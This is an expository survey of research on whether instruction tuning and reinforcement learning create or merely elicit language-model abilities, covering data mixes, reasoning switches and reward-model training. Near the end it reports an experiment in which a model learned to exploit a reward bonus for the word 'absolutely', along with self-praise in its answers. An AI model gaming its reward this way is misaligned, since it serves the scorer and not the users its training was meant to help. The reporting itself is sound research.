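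The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the weights. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of word problems would need to contain a working knowledge of English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model it might be short. The difference between the two lengths, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds if there are many useful tasks that are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

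No procedure can compute the shortest length in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore look for short programs that work, and the length of each one gives an upper limit. They write the programs in Python and do not count standard software libraries. The programs adapt the model in one of three ways:

- Data programs contain training examples and tune the model on them before it answers. The model's own predictions compress the examples, so tokens that it finds likely take up very little space.
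- Parameter programs contain a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which training has already fitted to the task.
- Prompt programs contain a few worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task, and put them in front of each question. The weights stay as they are.

In the main example, GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, prompts gave modest gains at the shortest lengths. Data programs did best at medium lengths, and parameter programs did best at the longest.

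The pretrained models, taken from the end of the first training stage, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Much of that length is probably the Python script. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%. These versions predate Olmo 3's midtraining, so the instruction data that the developers added in that stage can't explain the result.

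The best scores of the smaller pretrained models sometimes required far longer programs. Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable conditions such as writing only in lowercase. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K, enough to store a complete new set of weights for the model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference.

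Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training makes it easy to reach. In their results, the best GSM8K score from any program they tried also rose, from 58.4% with the pretrained version of SmolLM3 to 82.8% with the post-trained version. Some of this gain may come from midtraining, which took place between the two versions.

The post-training data of both models also included examples for GSM8K and IFEval. The team notes that this could partly explain why such short programs were enough. The drop in complexity is therefore weak evidence that the mix doesn't matter. One would also expect this drop if the mix determines which abilities become easy to reach.

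### The objection from more data

If tuning only selects a format, performance should stop improving after a few examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Scores, $P$, followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. The models were still improving at the largest dataset sizes, although scores cannot follow such a curve past 100%.

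They also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors in the mathematics answers largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling.

In their most telling comparison, they kept the number of examples fixed and changed the type. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet in GPT-4o's comparisons of the two models' answers to these same problems, the LIMA model's answers won 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's won 0.24%. This casts doubt on how much win rates can show about reasoning, and the results of LIMA and of Hewitt and colleagues both depend on judged preferences.

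The LIMA-tuned model may have been able to do the mathematics despite scoring only 14.7%. When An and colleagues tuned the slightly later Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, it scored 50.6% on GSM8K with eight solved problems in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for the untuned model under the same conditions. The comparison is rough because the models and tuning methods differ, but it suggests that much of the gap arose because the model didn't use an ability it had. Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether their models improved at reasoning or learned to apply the ability they already had.

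Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis, properly stated, does not claim that a few examples are enough for the best possible score. Their definition includes the target score because a good score may need very little information even if the best score needs a great deal. Even their largest programs hardly improved on the 78.4% that Olmo 3 32B reached with 151 kilobytes.

This answers the objection, but it also weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short the program or how high the score must be, so the hypothesis is compatible with almost any learning curve. The reply also doesn't explain the gap between 14.7% and 46.5%, which came from changing only the type of prompt.

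### Abilities within reach but out of use

Task complexity depends on the best program that exists, whether or not anyone runs it. For the question about the fallen footbridge, an instruction to list five possible causes and check each against every detail takes about 500 bits before compression. If adding it produces a sound diagnosis, the task has low complexity for that model. The model may still give a list of common causes to everyone who simply asks what happened. A user who knew to add the instruction would already know what kind of reasoning the question needs.

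Complexity is also defined for one task at a time. There may be one short program for word problems, another for translation and another for finding hidden causes. A tuning dataset has to serve as all of these programs at once, and a given dataset may not include every one, even if each is short. The work on response tuning and single tasks suggests that almost any data will bring out the general ability to answer requests, but it doesn't show the same for abductive reasoning.

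Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour. The model produces behaviours in "basins" reliably in ordinary use. Those in "tails" are rare on a first attempt but turn up if one samples many answers. Those behind "barriers" require unlikely intermediate steps.

Li and Liu treat much of post-training as a reweighting of behaviours that the base model can already produce. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the best solution satisfies

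$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities of responses $a$ and $b$ before and after training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a base model gives a careful diagnosis of the footbridge once in a thousand attempts and a list of common causes half the time. The diagnosis becomes the more likely answer only if its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, is greater than $\log 500$, or about 6.2. If the reward model scores both answers equally, their relative odds don't change at all.

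In instruction tuning, the examples take the place of the reward in reinforcement learning. As Li and Liu point out, they provide no signal toward a behaviour they never show. So even if tuning creates no abilities, the mix of examples can still determine which rarely used abilities the model comes to use regularly.

An experiment with German texts supports this view. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a text. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Several base models had answered poorly even though their internal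 states contained the right answer, and post-training corrected them.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to otherwise identical tuning data. The model's internal representation of the texts changed little, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but its answers changed a great deal. They improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on students' chat messages the model began to tend to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

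## The view that models use the skills their tuning data practises

Laubrock's result fits the view that abilities come from pretraining but tuning determines when a model uses them. On this view, the range of tasks in the tuning data matters a great deal. A model that has practised checking and hypothesis testing only on mathematics problems would tend to do both only when a prompt looks like a mathematics problem. If someone asked it what happened to a footbridge, it would tend to give a fluent explanation without doing either.

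Several experiments show that training can link a kind of prompt to a way of answering. The claim that generic prompts in the tuning data create the wrong links rests mostly on argument and users' experience.

### Complaints about instant answers

*LLMs for Alignment Research*, an April 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, compares chat models to "a nervous intern desperate to prove themselves". Demski's brother had told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and Bing immediately replied with a reasonable list of things to consider. But he already had a specific idea and hadn't finished explaining it, so a question about the game would have helped him more.

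Demski connects this habit to tuning, since companies mostly tune models to take a prompt and return an answer. Demski also describes Claude as useful for programming but poor at mathematical philosophy, although both involve turning ordinary language into formal specifications. Demski considers other explanations, such as mathematical philosophy being harder and having less training data, and reports no systematic experiments.

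A software developer who built business tools on chat models made a related complaint that year. The developer said that the models often stated a conclusion in the first sentence and spent the rest of the answer justifying it. They seldom tried an argument, noticed that it failed and tried another. The developer thought this came partly from pretraining, because most published text leaves out failed attempts, and that chat tuning added distortions of its own. Both complaints were made before models that write reasoning traces became common.

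Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, argue that pretraining text supplies latent abilities and that instruction data shapes how these are "activated and expressed". In their example, a model that reads many quarterly financial reports in pretraining has chances to learn to compare one quarter with the next, but may still fail when asked for a growth rate. A question and answer written from such a report turns the comparison into an explicit task. They add that instruction data can't make up for abilities missing from the underlying text.

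This view is a framework rather than a finding. In one case study, a model had 128 attempts at each problem from a 2025 mathematics contest. Training it on instruction examples matched to its weak points raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 6.67% to 26.67%. The examples may have activated an ability the model already had, or they may have taught it a new one.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) comes closer to testing Demski's complaint. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 replaced the supporter in emotional-support conversations between people. It never asked for clarification, and it asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its turns, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters. Questions were also scarce in the training data the researchers examined. The assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a popular instruction dataset.

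However, when the researchers tuned the open model Mistral 7B on UltraChat, further tuning had no measurable effect on how well its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. Preference training made the match worse. The preference data discouraged questions, which appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. So the habit Demski describes may come more from preference training than from instruction data.

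A prompt that told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions nearly quadrupled its follow-up questions, to well above the human rate. It also produced a few requests for clarification, but their placement matched people's no better than chance. Choosing when to ask may be a skill that models need to practise separately from asking.

Answering too early does seem to hurt models' performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes tests in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. On mathematics and coding tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, but it held for every model tested.

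### How a mix links answers to prompts

The argument for coverage starts from the training loss. Let $s_k$ be the share of all response tokens that belong to prompt type $k$, and let $\ell_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on those tokens. The average loss over the whole dataset is then

$$\bar{L}(\theta) = \sum_k s_k \, \ell_k(\theta)$$

If generic prompts supply 60% of the response tokens and mathematics supplies 10%, a given drop in average loss per token lowers the total training loss six times as much on generic prompts as on mathematics. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that predicts the loss on held-out data from the amount of each type of training data, allowing for interactions between types, and picks the shares that minimise the predicted loss.

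A large model may not have to sacrifice one type of prompt for another, because it can lower the loss on both by explaining when a prompt looks like a request for information and reasoning when it looks like an exercise. The share of each type in the tuning data then matters most for prompts that could belong to either.

Suppose that 80% of the examples in an imaginary dataset are generic prompts with expository answers, and 20% are exercises with reasoned answers. Suppose also that 90% of the generic prompts and 10% of the exercises have conversational wording. Among conversational prompts, the fraction with reasoned answers is

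$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

A model that could use only a prompt's wording and matched the frequencies in its data would reason about the fallen footbridge 3% of the time. If exercises made up 80% of the dataset, the figure would be 31%. If the shares stayed the same but half of the generic prompts had reasoned answers, it would be 51%. In this example, adding reasoning to the answers to generic prompts raises the figure more than quadrupling the share of exercises does.

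The calculation counts examples rather than tokens because a model that reasons usually starts at the beginning of its response, and each response has only one beginning, however long it is. A skill's share of tokens is therefore a better measure of how much practice it gets than of how often the model will use it.

Real models can use far more than the wording of a prompt, and they generalise in ways that such frequencies don't capture. For example, in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, some with reasoning traces and some with short answers, and marked each prompt to show which kind of answer to give. When prompts from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, carried the "no-think" marker for a short answer, the model still wrote 2,971 tokens on average and scored 77.4%. A model tuned only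 on short answers wrote 430 tokens and scored 53.1%.

Reasoning that the model had practised under one marker thus carried over to prompts with the other. The effect was much smaller on a harder contest, where the two models scored 5% and 2.3% without thinking. This transfer is useful to anyone who wants a model to reason on ordinary questions, and it weakens the claim that a skill stays with the prompts used to teach it.

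### What more use is worth

A simple calculation shows why proponents of this view care so much about when a model reasons. Imagine a model that solves 90% of a set of problems when it reasons and 30% when it doesn't. If people pose the problems as generic prompts, it reasons on only 20% of them. Its score is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

If a developer improves the model's ability so that it solves 95% of problems when it reasons, the score reaches 43%, and even perfect reasoning would bring it only to 44%. If the developer instead gets the model to reason on 80% of the prompts, with its ability unchanged, the score rises to 78%.

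More generally, if $u$ is the rate of use, $a$ the success rate with reasoning and $b$ the success rate without it, the score is $b + u(a-b)$. One more percentage point of use adds $a-b$ points, here 0.6, while one more point of ability adds $u$ points, here 0.2. Improving ability raises the score more once the model reasons on more than 60% of the prompts. A test that tells the model to reason will show the full improvement from 90% to 95% but not the low rate of use.

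The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on a large gap between $a$ and $b$. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that prompting models to reason step by step helped substantially only on mathematical, logical and algorithmic problems. If the imaginary model solved 85% of the problems without reasoning, making it reason on 80% of them instead of 20% would raise its score by only 3 percentage points. The paper's results come from prompting and predate most models with long reasoning traces, so they may underestimate how much reasoning now helps on other kinds of problem.

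The calculation also assumes that the model reasons on a random fifth of the problems. A model that reasons mainly where it needs to would lose much less. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model trained to choose when to reason. It skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of the MATH-500 problems but reasoned more often on harder contest problems. Its accuracy was higher on the problems where it didn't reason, presumably because they were easier.

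Training can directly change how often a model uses a skill. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports experiments on the small model Qwen3-8B, which by default always reasoned before calling a software tool. After supervised tuning, it reasoned about half the time. A simple form of preference training did not change how often it reasoned, while the paper's proposed method greatly reduced its reasoning and maintained accuracy.

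Failure to use a skill isn't always what limits a model's performance. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates a model's decision to ask a clarifying question from its accuracy once it has the missing information. In tuning experiments on conversations about financial data, improving the answers mattered at least as much as improving the decision to ask.

### A switch for reasoning

NVIDIA deliberately linked a prompt to a way of answering when it trained *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of open models. The developers collected problems with reasoning traces, most of them written by DeepSeek R1. They then sampled prompts from this collection and had other models answer them without traces. Each example carried a system instruction, which is text that the developer or user places before the conversation. The instruction was "detailed thinking on" for examples with traces and "detailed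 thinking off" for examples without them. Because the two kinds of example shared prompts, only the instruction reliably indicated which kind of answer should follow.

The switch had a large effect on the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.4% | 36.6% |
| Harder contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 61.3% | 3.0% |
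| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 54.1% | 39.4% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL V2 Live) | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Obeying checkable conditions (IFEval) | 79.3% | 82.1% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the gaps come from how the model answers and how much text it writes first. The MATH-500 scores are close to the 90% and 30% in the invented example. If this model reasoned on a fifth of those problems, it would score about 48%, and if it reasoned on four fifths, about 84%. On the last two tests, reasoning more often would barely raise the scores.

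Turning thinking off may suppress more than the reasoning trace. On MATH-500, the model with thinking off scored well below the 50.4% that NVIDIA reports for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The larger 49-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% with thinking off and 96.6% with it on.

About 29 million of the 33 million tuning examples belong to the "off" setting, yet the model reasons at length when instructed to. A minority of examples is enough when a clear signal marks them. Mathematics, code and science make up over 99% of the data, and only 8,574 chat examples include reasoning. The scores above don't measure whether the switch brings out good reasoning on open questions.

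*DART* (2026) points out that such switches are now common in both open and commercial models. The original problem remains, because a user or an automatic router still has to decide which questions need reasoning.

### Links that nobody planned

Models can learn accidental switches from ordinary training data, even though it contains no labelled ones. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) gives an early example. When researchers typed "Calculate:" before an arithmetic problem, ChatGPT worked through long expressions step by step and answered easy ones directly. Telling it to solve the equation step by step lowered its overall accuracy from 74% to 66%. It had evidently learned to reason through such exercises without being asked.

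Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, traced such a link to a model's midtraining data. Olmo 3 7B scored 42% on MATH-500 before any post-training. When they made each response begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it scored 78%, slightly better than a version trained with reinforcement learning (75%). The reinforcement learning had made this opening much more likely. "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining data.

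To test whether the data had created the link between "Okay" and higher accuracy, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix and trained the model again from the same starting point. Responses that began with "Chicken" then scored 37.2%, up from 2.4% under the original data and about the same as responses that began with "Okay". In another edit, the researchers put "Okay" where the data had introduced new questions. When a response began with "Okay", the model then wrote a question of its own, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

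The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then produced 17% accuracy, compared with 6% for the model trained on the original data. "Think step by step" produced 15% in the model trained on the edited data. An instruction can therefore bring out reasoning because of the text it appeared with in training, even if its words describe no method.

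This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from midtraining and mathematics. The effect may be unusually strong in models whose data contains many traces with the same opening, and the team found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. But the pattern is widespread. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that tuning datasets made from reasoning models' output repeat these stock openings, so new models inherit them.

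A model can also apply the wrong kind of reasoning because a problem looks familiar. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 well-known riddles and altered versions that needed no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday because three days have passed. The models were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. About half of the models' answers to the altered versions used an inventive reading that the question didn't need.

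None of the models used an extended thinking mode, which might have caught many of these errors. The associations also probably come from pretraining, where famous riddles appear with their solutions. Models did worse on the altered version of a riddle if they had memorised the original. The experiment supports the general idea that a prompt's appearance determines which kind of reasoning a model uses, but it can't show what the tuning mix contributes.

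Post-training may do more than select among abilities the base model already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine base models with versions trained to reason. They had each base model write the solution, and used the trained version to help choose when to nudge the base model's internal state toward behaviours such as checking or backtracking. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores for models trained only by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for models tuned on another model's reasoning traces.

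They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas tuning on traces adds new ones. The first conclusion supports the idea that the main obstacle can be getting a model to use an ability it already has. The second counts against the view that instruction examples only connect old abilities to new prompts, although the figure could also be low because the nudges failed to bring out abilities the base models had.

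### Whether the prompt or the response carries the lesson

One objection to blaming generic prompts is that, under the usual masked loss, the model practises only the response. If generic prompts came with careful reasoning, as millions do in the Nemotron-Cascade 2 data, they would give the model practice in reasoning. On this view, the problem is expository responses, and a developer could fix it without changing any prompts.

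Tuning data determines which skills a model practises, but the prompts in that data also affect when the model uses them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this by changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed. They tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The tuned model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. When they added the system instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

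This is probably because an instruction to write in Spanish already makes Spanish words likely, so they add little to the loss and training has little to correct. Without the instruction, Spanish words are unlikely, and training reduces the loss by making the model more likely to write Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues also found that the instruction had to describe the behaviour. In a related experiment on insecure code, an irrelevant instruction and a similar-looking one that left out the insecurity both failed.

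These experiments concern language, style and misbehaviour, so applying their results to reasoning is an extrapolation. If reasoning works the same way, training a model on prompts that tell it to think step by step would do less to make it reason without being told to than training it on the same responses to plain questions. A developer who wanted a model to work out why a footbridge fell would then need examples in which someone asks what happened and the response tests several explanations.

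## The view that open-ended reasoning is what tuning neglects

RLVR gives models little practice at reasoning about an essay outline, a meal plan or the fallen footbridge, because no simple program can check the answers. People who think tuning neglects open-ended reasoning worry more about this lack of practice than about the number of generic prompts in the data.

Experiments support part of this view. Models that learn to reason before answering everyday requests give better answers, at least according to model judges, and training on mathematics alone helps much less. But the tests mostly measure conversation and writing, and a model can do well on many of them without finding a hidden cause.

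### Mathematics-trained models in conversation

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested four models that other teams had trained to reason mainly about mathematics. One test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests. A judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 and scores it from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The three models built on Qwen scored between −29.8 and 15.8, while the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.2. The model built on Llama scored −10.2, slightly below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at −7.0.

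The pattern isn't uniform. OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the four, scored 47.7% on another chat test, AlpacaEval 2, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.1%. The four models also differ in many ways besides subject matter, so these scores can't show that mathematics is the cause.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already wrote reasoning traces. They gave it the same amount of reinforcement learning on either mathematics problems, chat prompts, or a roughly equal mix of the two.

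| Prompts for reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |
| Mathematics and chat | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |
| Chat | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |

Training on mathematics left both chat scores almost unchanged, which looks more like neglect than damage. But *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about images, reports that reinforcement learning on other tasks made open-ended conversation substantially worse. Adding open-ended prompts, with a judge model supplying the reward, raised conversation performance above its original level.

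Training on mathematics usually changes both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts. Before training, the model scored 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

| Prompts | Score with an answer checker | Score with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects, mostly scientific | 35.1% | 47.8% |
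| Chat | No reference answers to check | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics did improve conversation here, probably because even training on a single task can get a base model to answer requests, as Hewitt and colleagues found. But the improvement ended early. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, reached only 30.3%. On mathematics problems, replacing the checker with a reward model added less than five points, presumably because a reward model has little basis for ranking one correct solution above another.

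The model trained on chat prompts scored 79.2% on MATH-500, almost as high as the 79.8% scored by the model trained on mathematics with a checker. Yin and colleagues did not use an extended thinking mode, so their results show the value of open-ended prompts but not whether a long reasoning trace helps.

### Rewarding the answer that follows a reasoning trace

Bhaskar and colleagues tested that directly. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), takes the reasoning trace from RLVR and the reward model from RLHF. The three methods maximise different averages:

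$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{RLHF:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(y, x) \\
\text{RLVR:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,z) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} \\
\text{RLMT:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,z) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(y, x)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning trace, $y$ the final response, $\pi_\theta$ the model and $r$ the reward model's score. The RLVR reward is 1 if $y$ matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

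In RLMT, the reward model scores only the response, not the trace. In the version that worked best, the model writes eight attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the average of their scores from each score. If the average is 10 and one attempt scores 13, training makes that whole attempt more likely, including its trace. Letting the reward model score the trace along with the response lowered the average score on seven tests from 42.1 to 36.4.

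The prompts were about 7,500 requests from a conversational part of WildChat, which the Tülu 3 developers had selected. The team did 40 training runs on two model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three learning algorithms. In the main setting, they first tuned each model on 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so they asked it to write a plan before each answer.

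Every model that learned to reason had a control that trained on the same prompts and the same Gemini answers, with the plans removed. The control then went through the same reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace. The scores below are averages over WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHardV2 (a set of 500 difficult user requests).

| Starting model | Tuned, no reasoning | Tuned, reasoning | After RL, no reasoning | After RL, reasoning |
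|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended at 44.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without. Both versions used the same prompts and reward model, so the 8.2-point difference must come from the reasoning. This counts against the idea that generic prompts inevitably teach shallow answers.

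The control also improved a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.1 before any of this training, so about three quarters of its total gain came without reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning increased the advantage of reasoning for the two Instruct models but reduced it for the two base models, which had gained more from the Gemini plans.

Asking a model to reason, without further training, did not improve its scores. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged −28.7 with a prompt that asked for reasoning and −28.4 without one. After reinforcement learning applied directly to that model, the averages were 15.6 with reasoning and 9.8 without. When Bhaskar and colleagues told the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its average over two chat tests and a creative-writing test fell from 39.2 to 20.7. A better instruction might have done less harm, but a brief request was evidently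 not enough to make these models plan everyday answers well.

### What reasoning costs

Reasoning lowered some scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.8% for its control. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.2 to 80.9 on creative writing, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 50.6% to 45.2% on MATH-500.

Other losses affected the controls as well. On IFEval, the test of checkable conditions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to 61.2% without reasoning and to 57.1% with it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a response has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

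A newer reward model from the same developers raised the chat average of Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning from 35.4 to 39.0. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can preserve other abilities, and the average over all seven tests did rise slightly. But accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 61.7% to 47.7%, a large loss for a better conversational style.

### Which generic prompts

The choice of prompts made about as much difference as the reasoning did. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning of Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning, on prompts from two other sources. The chat average was 35.4 with the WildChat prompts, 32.2 with UltraFeedback (a popular collection for preference training), and 25.5 with a random sample of the Tülu 3 tuning data.

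They attribute the differences to UltraFeedback's many simple prompts and to the amount of mathematics and attempted misuse in Tülu 3. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the sources also differ in other ways. The number of prompts mattered less, as the average with only 2,000 WildChat prompts was 32.1, about the same as with UltraFeedback.

These prompts are generic only in a loose sense. In one example, a user asks for a series of tweets, and the model lists the requested conditions, plans the order of the tweets and checks the plan against the list. The results therefore apply more to varied requests from real users than to purely informational prompts. It is still unknown whether reasoning before answering a prompt like "tell me about volcanoes" teaches a model anything useful.

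### Planning without checking

Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct typically planned by laying out sections and subsections in order. Afterwards, it more often listed the conditions and subtopics first, grouped related ideas and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. The reasoning traces were short, at about 260 tokens for the version trained from the base model. Limiting them to fewer than 128 tokens cut that model's chat average from 35.4 to 27.2.

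This is useful work for a writer, but to answer the footbridge question, a model must test and reject possible causes. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reasoning in newer models by having Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the steps in traces from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The models often verified results and backtracked on mathematics problems, but on writing tasks they mostly set subgoals and rarely verified or backtracked.

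Reasoning also raised scores less on writing than on math. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised its WritingBench score from 71.2 to 71.8, its MATH-500 score from 86.8% to 96.4%, and its score on a 2025 math contest from 20.9% to 67.3%. WritingBench uses a judge's ratings while the math tests measure the percentage of correct answers, so the scales differ, and writing may benefit less from long reasoning. But the contrast is what one would expect if models had learned to check their work mainly where a program rewards correct answers.

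Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on traces in which a writer model drafts an answer, finds faults in it and revises it. The trained model scored 80.7 on WritingBench, compared with 78.8 for an ordinary distillation baseline. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 82.2, or to 83.8 with an extra reward for finding real faults and correcting them. Most of the improvement over the original model would therefore have come from distillation alone, and the practice at revision added a few points.

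### Judges, style and small models

Model judges and reward models may both give higher scores to a polished style, so training could raise scores without improving the reasoning. This bias could help explain why the best RLMT model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 54.1 on chat and creative writing, ahead of GPT-4o's 53.2. Raghavendra and colleagues had already shown that a judge can overwhelmingly rate one model's answers above another's even when the first model gets far fewer problems right.

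Length does not explain the advantage of reasoning, because reinforcement learning lengthened responses by 170 words with reasoning and 166 without. The reasoning model also added fewer bullet points, but it more often praised its own answer and more often ended with an offer designed to keep the user talking. In one test, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's responses and 19% of the control's. By step 100, both were above 90%. Reasoning apparently helped the model learn to exploit the bonus sooner.

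Bhaskar and colleagues themselves also ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts, without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B to its control on 31 of the 50 prompts (62%). The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The case for open-ended training in general is stronger. Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare their models on AlpacaEval 2. It gave lower scores throughout, but the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 21.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model also kept its lead on another chat test after a correction for length and formatting.

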